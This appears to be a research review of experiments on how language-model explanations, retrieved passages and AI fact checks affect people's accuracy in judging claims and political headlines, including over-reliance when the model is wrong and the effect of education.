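# Language-model assistance in human fact-checking: its effect on accuracy and the role of education

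## The verification task and how the benefit of help is measured

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true. Professional fact-checkers read sources, compare evidence and publish a verdict, but this is slow and expensive, so they cover only a fraction of the claims in circulation. Most people who meet a doubtful claim have to judge it themselves. They rely on what they already know, search the web, or ask a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions in fluent prose. Models answer quickly and are often right, but they also give false answers with invented supporting details, so consulting one may leave a person better or worse informed.

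Researchers have run controlled experiments on how language-model assistance affects people's accuracy in fact-checking, and a few have examined whether the effect depends on education. Their results look inconsistent because the teams measured different things and made different comparisons.

### The task

The basic task is claim verification. A participant reads a statement and judges it true or false, and the researchers compare that judgement with a reference answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons", which is true. Unaided accuracy is the share of claims that people judge correctly without a tool. Assisted accuracy is the share they judge correctly when they have a tool but still make the final judgement themselves. Model-alone accuracy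 is the share that the model gets right with no person involved.

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims are true. If half are true, random guessing yields about 50%. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a sample from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. Two thirds of the claims in the sample are refuted, so someone who answered "refuted" every time would score 66%.

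### Where the reference answers come from

Many reference answers come from professional fact-checkers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes one routine in which an expert and a researcher revise a draft until the expert is satisfied, and the whole team then discusses the verdict. These verdicts are seldom simply true or false. The American fact-checker PolitiFact, for example, has six ratings, from "true" down to "pants on fire". Experimenters who want two categories must choose where to divide the scale, and *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts even the "mixture" rating of Snopes, another American fact-checker, as false.

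*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared the ratings that two professional organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, gave to 749 claims both had checked. The ratings were identical for 521 claims. Most of the other 228 differed because the organisations use different scales, stressed different parts of a claim, or had checked slightly different claims. For example, Snopes rated a supposed 21% pay rise for members of Congress "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Only one pair of ratings really contradicted each other. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only about 6% of Snopes claims, and an earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite found weaker agreement on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

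Reference answers can also come from Wikipedia. Si and colleagues took their claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that people wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool other players. The claims are hard, but they are mostly trivia in which readers have no stake. A third source is official rumour-refutation sites, from which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 Chinese news items for *CANDY*. One item reports that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed twelve people over a land dispute; the reference answer is "misinformation", because the police investigated and found no such case. This scoring treats the authorities' findings as final. Because the items are dated, researchers can test a model on events after its knowledge cut-off, the date on which its training data end.

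Some reference answers are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 items from 14 public datasets in which the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. They used language models to pick out 344 suspicious items and read those by hand. Of the full set, 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. These are minimum figures, since nobody reread the rest. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts re-examined 30 claims on which an automatic checker and the dataset disagreed, and sided with the checker on 28, although they could use language-model tools themselves. *MERMAID* (2026) attributes some labelling problems to claims that lack a time or place, or that have several parts of which only some are true. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* included a "false" headline, about bats as the source of the virus, that the researchers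 realised after the study was more misleading or unverified than untrue. Dropping it did not change their results.

Random label errors make any benefit look smaller than it is. If 7% of the labels in a true-or-false test are wrong, a real gain of 15 percentage points is measured as about 13.

### What people receive, and the choice of baseline

Experimenters compare some or all of five conditions:

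- **No help.** Participants see only the claim.
- **Web search.** They use a search engine and choose their own queries and pages.
- **Retrieved passages.** Software finds text that bears on the claim, and everyone reads the same passages. Si and colleagues showed ten paragraphs from Wikipedia.
- **A model's explanation.** Participants read a short text that gives a verdict and reasons for it.
- **A model with web retrieval.** The model looks for evidence before it answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built one that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects quotations and then rates the sentence.

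An explanation contains a verdict that the reader can copy, while passages leave the reader to work one out. It also matters whether the help appears automatically or only on request. In the experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), some participants saw ChatGPT's fact check under every headline, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Those who click are self-selected, so their results reflect both the effect of the text and the traits of people who want to read it.

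Whether the help worked depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people score 60% unaided, 72% with web search and 74% with a model's explanation, while the model alone scores 80%. The explanation raises people's scores by 14 percentage points compared with no help and by 2 points compared with search, but people with the explanation still score 6 points lower than the model alone.

The same pattern appears in the wider literature on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on many kinds of task. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), uses "human augmentation"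 for beating the person alone and "human-AI synergy" for beating both the person alone and the AI alone. For someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot, a comparison with web search may be more useful than either of these, because search is usually the realistic alternative, but that comparison requires an experiment with a search condition.

### Accuracy, discernment and other outcomes

*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends discernment as the main outcome, meaning belief in true items minus belief in false items. Some researchers measure only belief in false items, which can mislead. Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, so discernment is 30 points. A warning then makes everyone more suspicious, and belief falls to 58% for true headlines and 28% for false ones. Researchers who had shown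 only false headlines would report a 12-point improvement, but discernment is still 30 points. With yes-or-no answers and equal numbers of true and false items, accuracy is always 50% plus half of discernment, so it also stays the same, at 65%.

The warning could do harm outside the laboratory. Guay and colleagues point out that true news is far more common there than false news. If nine headlines in ten are true, the warning lowers accuracy from 69% to about 59%. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people distinguish true from false news well but already lean slightly towards disbelief, as they are somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones.

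Willingness to share is a separate outcome, because people can believe a headline without wanting to pass it on. Experimenters often put the two questions to separate groups, since asking about accuracy can change what people say they would share. Confidence matters mainly in relation to accuracy, because a tool that makes people surer of their wrong answers is harmful even if their score stays the same. When two tools are equally accurate, researchers can compare them by time per claim.

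### Splitting accuracy by whether the model is right

A model's help tends to raise accuracy where the model is right and lower it where the model is wrong. Let *q* be model-alone accuracy. Then

assisted accuracy = *q* × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy when the model is wrong).

This is only bookkeeping, but it explains a good deal. Take 100 claims and a model that is right on 80 of them, with these invented results:

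| | Model right (80 claims) | Model wrong (20 claims) | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| People with the model | 85% | 30% | 74% |

The assisted score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74. Help added 18.4 correct answers where the model was right and removed 4.4 where it was wrong, a net gain of 14. If the model were right only half the time, the same readers' assisted score would be 57.5. A result from one model therefore does not carry over to a better or worse one.

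Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, so that people do worse than they would alone. In the table, it is the fall in accuracy from 52% to 30% on the 20 claims the model got wrong. Some researchers use a broader definition, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the traditional view. It counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, which here would be 70% of the 20 claims. But unaided people already got 48% of those claims wrong, so only the other 22 percentage points can be attributed to the model. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting the model when it is right, as people did on 15% of the 80 claims it got right.

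To see who changed their mind, researchers can collect one answer before the advice and another after it, as most experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. When the first answer differs from the AI's, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts switching to wrong advice as over-reliance and not switching to right advice as under-reliance. But having to commit to an answer first can itself make people more critical of the advice.

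How often people follow the model's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how much it helps them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. Reliance is also different from trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as something people do, whatever they feel about the system. They also note that a language model's answer can be partly correct, and such an answer fits neither column of the table.

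Complementarity means that a person and a model together have a strictly lower error than either has alone (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*). When the model is the more accurate of the two, people must correct its mistakes more often than they reject its correct verdicts. In the example, people correct 6 of the model's mistakes but reject 12 of its correct verdicts, so the pair's accuracy is 74%, compared with 80% for the model alone. There may also be few mistakes that people can correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

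Wrong reference answers particularly distort measures of over-reliance. Suppose a model is actually right on 95% of true-or-false claims, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong at random. About half of the model's apparent mistakes are then errors in the reference answers, and a participant who sensibly follows the model on those claims is counted as over-reliant. That share rises as the model becomes more accurate.

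### Comparing gains between groups

Ferrario and colleagues warn that a good average can hide failures in particular subgroups, which can be defined by education. Each group's gain is its assisted accuracy minus its unaided accuracy, and an education interaction is the difference between two groups' gains. For example, if accuracy rises from 55% to 70% among people with less schooling and from 75% to 87% among people with more, the gains are 15 and 12 percentage points. The interaction is then 3 points in favour of those with less schooling, although they still score lower.

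Groups that start with lower accuracy have more room to gain. If everyone in the example copied the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time, the gains would be 35 and 15 points. The 20-point interaction would equal the original gap between the groups, and it would not mean that one group had used the model more skilfully than the other.

Which group benefits more can also depend on whether benefit is measured in percentage points or as the share of errors removed. In the first example, the less-schooled group gained 15 percentage points by removing 33% of its errors (15 of 45 per hundred claims), while the more-schooled group gained 12 points by removing 48% (12 of 25). *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) contains a case, devised for another purpose, in which two people differ only in their starting accuracy. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake is 50% accurate. Both use an AI that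 is right one time in ten, and both can always tell when it is right, so Avery rises to 82% and Blake to 55%. Blake gains more than twice as many points, although both remove a tenth of their errors.

The gain in percentage points better measures how many more claims a group will judge correctly, while the share of errors removed better reflects how well the group used the help. Readers can calculate both if researchers report each education group's accuracy with and without help. With groups of equal size and similar variation in scores, an experiment needs about four times as many participants to estimate the difference between the two groups' gains (the education interaction) as precisely as the overall gain. Researchers need to test this difference directly, because a statistically significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not establish that the gains differ.

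## A model's explanation compared with retrieved passages

Someone checking a claim can read the evidence or a model's account of it, which is much shorter but may give the wrong verdict. Si and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 80 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They split the participants into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a pool of 200. Checking any of these claims required at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia. Nobody had a time limit, and the instructions discouraged searching the web.

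One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant to each claim, averaging 188 words each. A third group read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT in mid-2023 and that later models have long overtaken. GPT-3.5 used the same ten paragraphs to write its explanations, and its accuracy on the claims was 78% with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them.

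People judged 59% of claims correctly with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Both kinds of help clearly improved accuracy, and the one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Readers of explanations were also faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for readers of passages, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On these figures explanations look like the better tool, although someone who copied GPT-3.5's verdict every time would have scored 78%.

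### When the explanation is wrong

The averages don't show the large difference between the claims GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong. The table also includes a group that got arguments for both sides and a group that got the passages and the explanation together.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | All claims | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
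| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% | |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% | 2.7 |

(The two "about" figures come from the accuracy identity with *q* at 78%. For explanations alone the identity gives 76% rather than the reported 74%, so they may be a point or two out.)

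When the explanation was wrong, people were 14 percentage points less accurate than with no help, and well below chance. These claims were hard for everyone, and even people with the passages were right only 54% of the time, partly because the ten paragraphs sometimes lacked a needed sentence. GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of claims when the paragraphs contained all the evidence and on 67.6% when they did not. People were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

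Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed the errors. When asked how they had decided, they often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

In 40.7% of the cases where people rejected a wrong explanation, they had caught the model contradicting itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. People also rejected correct explanations, most often because they guessed or relied on something they thought they knew. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz after half-remembering it from a tour.

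### How accurate the model has to be

Explanations gain 8 points over passages when the model is right (87 − 79) and lose 19 when it is wrong (54 − 35). With *q* again standing for model-alone accuracy, the advantage of explanations in percentage points is

8*q* − 19(1 − *q*) = 27*q* − 19,

which is zero when *q* is 19/27, or about 70%. GPT-3.5, at 78%, was just above this break-even point, which is why the two groups came out almost level. A model that was right on 90% of claims would put explanations about 5 points ahead. GPT-3.5 without the Wikipedia paragraphs, at 59.5%, would put them about 3 points behind. Compared with no help, the bar is much lower: explanations raise accuracy as long as the model is right more than 35% of the time.

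This calculation treats a better model as one that faces an easier mix of claims, so people with passages improve as well. If instead the claims stay the same and only the model improves, people with passages stay at 73%, and the break-even point moves to 73%.

Both figures are imprecise, because each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong and the participants varied a lot. Judging by the spread that Si and colleagues report, the standard error is about 5 points for the 8-point gain and about 8.5 points for the 19-point loss. The break-even point would be near 90% if both figures were one standard error less favourable to explanations, and near 45% if both were one standard error more favourable.

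The 35% also may not carry over to a better model. If people catch errors mainly by spotting contradictions, and better models contradict themselves less, people will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, where raters saw a model's answer with its justification and judged whether the answer was correct. Across seven models and five sets of maths and factual questions, raters tended to do worst with the most accurate models, mainly because they accepted more of the wrong answers. In one model tracked through training, part of the decline in raters' performance came from the stage that trains a model to write answers people prefer.

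Most of this work used language models as raters. The human check involved 19 students and 40 maths problems, and the students were slightly less accurate with the justification (80.9%) than without it (83.6%). It is also hard to tell whether raters' errors come from persuasive writing or difficult questions, since a strong model's remaining mistakes will tend to fall on questions that are hard for raters too. The cause makes no difference to the break-even point. If accuracy on claims with wrong explanations fell from 35% to 20% and all else stayed the same, the model would have to be right on 81% of claims, rather than 70%, to break even.

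But this matters less when the model is more accurate. If a model were right on 95% of Si and colleagues' claims, and readers still accepted 87% of its correct verdicts but never caught its mistakes, they would score 83%, ten points above the people with passages. Explanations from a sufficiently accurate model are therefore better than passages on average, even for readers who can't detect its errors. Those readers would still have no protection on the claims the model gets wrong, which may be the ones that matter most to them.

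### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote an argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and participants read both side by side, so they no longer had a single verdict to copy. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right.

The loss arose because GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for false claims. One such claim ranked Joe Torre third in all-time wins among baseball managers. The model's argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. Participants most often said they chose the side that seemed stronger (41.8% of the reasons they gave). In another 26.9% of cases, the choice was easier because both arguments ended up supporting the same answer.

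The remedy raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the model's explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right. These effects cancel out when the model is right 60% of the time, and above that rate people do better with the ordinary explanation. GPT-3.5 was above that rate, so the remedy lowered accuracy overall. People were also no more accurate with it than with the retrieved passages.

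A later experiment seems at first to contradict this. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking with GPT-4o, a newer model. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single copy.

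The single adviser, however, argued for the correct side only half the time, because the researchers assigned its position at random. Their results by session imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and about 37% when it was wrong, close to the 87% and 35% in Si and colleagues' experiment. At the 84% and 37% rates, an adviser that was right on 70% of claims would have matched the debate. With an adviser that was right on 50%, Si and colleagues' numbers would also favour two-sided arguments, by 64% to 61%. Both experiments therefore fit the conclusion that hearing both sides helps when the alternative is an unreliable adviser. However, Rahman and colleagues had the model argue for falsehoods on purpose, and an honest mistake may read differently.

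### Passages and explanation together

Si and colleagues' other remedy was to show the passages alongside the explanation, with citations linking the two. People were then 87% accurate when the explanation was right and 43% accurate when it was wrong, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim. None of these results differed statistically significantly from those for passages alone or the explanation alone, and the researchers concluded that the combination offers no benefit over passages alone.

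That conclusion is stronger than 16 people per group can support. The combination's measured accuracy was about 77%, the highest of the five conditions and about 4 points above passages alone. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real gain that small. It is clearer that reading the passages as well takes away the speed that made the explanation attractive.

People may use evidence differently when they can choose whether to open it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. These rates did not differ significantly between people who also got a written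 explanation and people who did not.

Explanations did reduce how much people read. Of the participants given one, 55% to 57% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of those without one. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is available. This is plausible, but their participants could always decline to decide, unlike those in Si and colleagues' experiment. The set-up also directed attention towards the AI. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, people tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the team changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

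Readers check evidence less diligently when it is on another website. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people answers to factual questions with or without links to sources. Links reduced over-reliance, but people clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time, according to Warren and colleagues. The reputation of the linked sites may have reduced over-reliance more than their content did.

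### Checking a claim step by step

Another way to make people engage with the evidence is to break the claim into parts. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, using claims with three parts. One claim about a moth, for example, covered who described it and when, where it lives, and how long its forewings are. Like the system Jain and colleagues built, their AI system handles the parts separately, but it gives a verdict on each part before combining them.

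The 233 participants each judged ten claims with Wikipedia documents at hand, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the ten claims. People in the control group judged each claim as a whole and saw only the AI's final verdict. A second group also saw the AI's answer to each part of the claim. A third group worked through the parts themselves before seeing the AI's answers, and a fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was. The table's separate figures for when the AI was right and when it was wrong are averages of the published results for individual claims.

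| Procedure | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, final verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Whole claim, AI's steps shown | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Step by step | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Step by step, with document ratings | 74% | 32% | 62% |

The simplest procedure did best. He and colleagues argue that working step by step can still help when the AI's advice is misleading, but their results support this only weakly. On the moth claim, 26% of people who worked step by step reached the right answer, compared with 9% of the control group. On a claim about the renaming of the Orient Express company, where the AI had got two of the three parts wrong, 15% were right, compared with 33% of the control group. Across the three misleading claims, the two groups did equally well. The stepwise group did better only than the people who had seen the AI's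 steps without doing the work themselves, and three claims is a very small sample.

Working step by step also made people more likely to reject good advice. A mistake on one part can lead someone to overrule a correct verdict. Participants who judged the parts more accurately scored 70% overall and the rest scored 58%, although this difference may only reflect how careful each person was throughout the task. Rating the documents made the task more mentally demanding, and accuracy dropped further.

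The control group's 86% and 34% again look similar to the results with GPT-3.5's explanations. Everyone in this study had the documents and gave an answer before seeing the AI's verdict, yet when the verdict was wrong, their final answers were still wrong about two times in three. But He and colleagues did not test anyone without AI advice, so the difficulty of the claims may have caused some of those errors.

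### Vetting answers that an AI has extracted

A similar choice between evidence and explanation arises when people check an AI's work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to vet answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. Participants were split into three groups of 54. The first group had the full article, the second had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

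Accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, but these differences were not statistically significant. Speed differed more, with people taking 45.8 seconds per correct judgement with the article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Si and colleagues also found similar overall accuracy and faster decisions when people read an explanation.

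The groups again had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right, while people with paragraphs accepted 64.7%. Together with the accuracy scores, these rates imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. People with explanations made up for this by accepting 98% of the right answers, compared with 84% for those with paragraphs. By the same break-even calculation, explanations would beat paragraphs once the AI's answers were right about 74% of the time, close to the 70% threshold from Si and colleagues' data.

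Over-reliance was worst for answers that were lists or summaries. For short answers, such as a location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. People who were shown explanations also reported more trust in the AI that produced the answers, though they trusted the explanations no more than other people trusted the article or the paragraphs.

The task differs from fact-checking in ways that limit the comparison. Participants judged whether an answer matched one article, rather than whether a statement about the world was true, and no group worked without help. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which people had not opened the supporting material, so the results describe only users who open it. The errors were artificial because the AI had extracted all 15 answers correctly, and the researchers then had it write plausible wrong ones.

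The explanations were artificial too. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had told that model to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. A model trying to check the answers against the article would probably have flagged many more errors, and people reading its explanations would then have caught more than 40% of the errors.

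## Model fact checks attached to political headlines

People reading political news, unlike people judging Wikipedia trivia, often care whether it is true. On social media, they may also see a fact check under a headline without asking for one. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues recreated this situation in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in the journal PNAS in December 2024. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and main analyses in advance.

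The 2,159 US participants all saw the same 40 real headlines, formatted like Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. One false headline, from a satire site, claimed that Joe Biden had bought the film rights to a movie to annoy Donald Trump. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. In both groups, some people saw no fact checks, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact checks written by a person.

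ChatGPT wrote its fact checks in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. The researchers gave it each headline without the publisher's name and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on 13.

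| What people saw | Accuracy of beliefs | Change in belief discernment | Change in sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact check | about 70% | | |
| ChatGPT's, always shown | about 67% | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's, on request | about 70% | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| A person's | about 79% | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

(Sharing discernment is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones. The accuracy figures follow from belief discernment, which was about 39 points with no fact check.)

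Only the human fact checks made a statistically significant difference. For ChatGPT's always-visible fact checks, the 95% confidence interval for belief discernment runs from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, which makes a large benefit unlikely. That interval accounts for differences between participants but not between headlines. An analysis that accounts for both has a standard error of 3.6 points, which would raise the upper end of the interval to a gain of about 2.6 points.

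### The effect of each verdict

The averages combine very different verdicts. The next table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's fact checks with people who saw none, adjusting for age and education.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 points | +9.1 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 points | +4.5 points |
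| True | False | 4 | −12.0 points | +1.5 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 points | +7.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 points | +4.7 points |

Without the adjustment, four of these ten changes are significant. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labeled them false (−12.8 points) and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain (+9.1). They were also more willing to share true headlines that it labeled true (+11.1) and false headlines for which its verdict was uncertain (+9.8). These comparisons were exploratory, and some used only two to four headlines.

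Belief in false headlines did not fall even when ChatGPT correctly called them false, and across all 20 false headlines it rose by about 3.6 points. Among the 20 true headlines, belief rose slightly for 16, which added 1.5 points to the average, but fell for the four that ChatGPT called false, which subtracted 2.4 points. Sharing discernment barely changed because people became about 5 points more willing to share both true and false headlines.

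It is unclear why correct warnings failed. The human fact checks, which were always right, reduced belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points. People in other settings also resist good advice that contradicts them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, one of them on news headlines, and found that people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

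The attention check may have contributed too. DeVerna and colleagues told participants to answer "yes" to a made-up headline about a yellow sky, and excluded everyone who didn't. Between 54% and 67% of people in the belief conditions failed. Someone who answered "yes" to everything would have passed, so the remaining sample may contain too many people whose answers no fact check could have changed.

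ChatGPT's verdicts contained more useful information than readers got from them. Someone who rejected every headline it labeled false and believed all the others would have been right on 34 of the 40, or 85%. But participants had no way of knowing that the headlines it labeled "unsure" were usually true. DeVerna and colleagues suspect this happened because the true headlines were more recent, so the stories were less likely to be in the model's training data.

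Requiring the model to give a definite verdict would not have solved the problem. When the team later asked GPT-3.5 to answer only "true" or "false", it labeled 13 of the 20 true headlines false. If readers had reacted to these verdicts as they did to the original ones, belief in true headlines would have fallen by about 6 points.

### What the human fact checks can show

Each human fact check opened with a plain verdict, such as "The above claim is False", and included whether the publisher was trustworthy, so the 18-point gain from these fact checks does not measure the advantage of human writers over AI. For the Biden headline, the human fact check cited the site's description of itself as satire. ChatGPT did not have the headline's source, so it could only call the claim highly unlikely.

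The researchers added the human condition at the request of the journal's reviewers and collected its data between March and June 2024, a year after the rest. They compared these participants with people recruited in 2023, so part of the 18 points could also reflect differences between the two samples.

A model that labelled true headlines correctly might still not do as well as the human fact checks. If it was right about all 40 headlines and people reacted as they did to ChatGPT's correct verdicts, belief would rise by 4.8 points for true headlines and 2.9 for false ones, so discernment would improve by only about 2 points. This projection may be too pessimistic, since ChatGPT confirmed just three of the 40 headlines, and readers might take a "true" verdict more seriously from a tool that gave it more often. The experiment shows that hesitant and sometimes wrong fact checks from a 2023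 model did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, but it did not test how people would respond to an accurate model with clear verdicts and evidence from the web.

### People who asked for the fact check

In the on-request condition, participants opened the fact check for slightly more than half of the headlines on average. About half of the participants opened nearly all of the 40 fact checks (36.7 on average), while the others opened an average of 7.5.

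People who opened the fact check were 29 points more likely to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false than people who did not open it. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every type. These differences don't establish that the fact checks were harmful, because the comparison is largely between people who open everything and people who open almost nothing. The randomised comparison, which includes everyone who had the button whether or not they used it, shows almost no change in discernment.

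DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and opened the fact check to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong. A habit of answering "yes" could explain part of the pattern, because participants also had to answer "yes" to see the fact check.

Self-selection also occurs outside experiments. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, in 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

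### Newer models with web search

Results with newer models are more encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) studied 705 US adults, who each questioned a live chatbot about eight recent political headlines, half of them false. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The researchers gave it either a left-leaning or a right-leaning persona and restricted its news sources to match. It correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the version and the experiment. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation.

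| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct "false" verdicts clearly reduced trust in headlines and correct "true" verdicts raised it, unlike ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as correctly calling it true raised it. If the chatbot was right about 85% of true headlines and 90% of false ones, and wrong about the rest, the first experiment's figures imply that the gap in trust between true and false headlines widened by about 1.3 points.

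The effect of uncertain verdicts is unclear. When the chatbot called a true headline unverifiable, trust fell by 0.63 in the first experiment and rose by 0.19 in the second. Calling a false headline unverifiable lowered trust in both experiments, whereas in the earlier study, belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

He, Horne and Nevo offer three reasons for the difference from the earlier study: their chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, their headlines were all from the previous six months, and participants could ask it questions instead of reading a screenshot. The measurements also differed, because DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups who answered once, while He, Horne and Nevo asked the same people twice. Nobody in the later study re-rated the headlines without the chatbot, so some of the change may come from people giving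 the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The chatbot's task was also easier than it might be elsewhere, because its instructions were to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the false headlines came from such sites.

The chatbot's politics made little difference. In their first experiment, He, Horne and Nevo found that trust in correctly labelled true headlines rose less when both the headline and the chatbot seemed politically distant from the participant. They did not find this for false headlines or in the second experiment. Participants in the second experiment chose their chatbot, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one that shared their politics.

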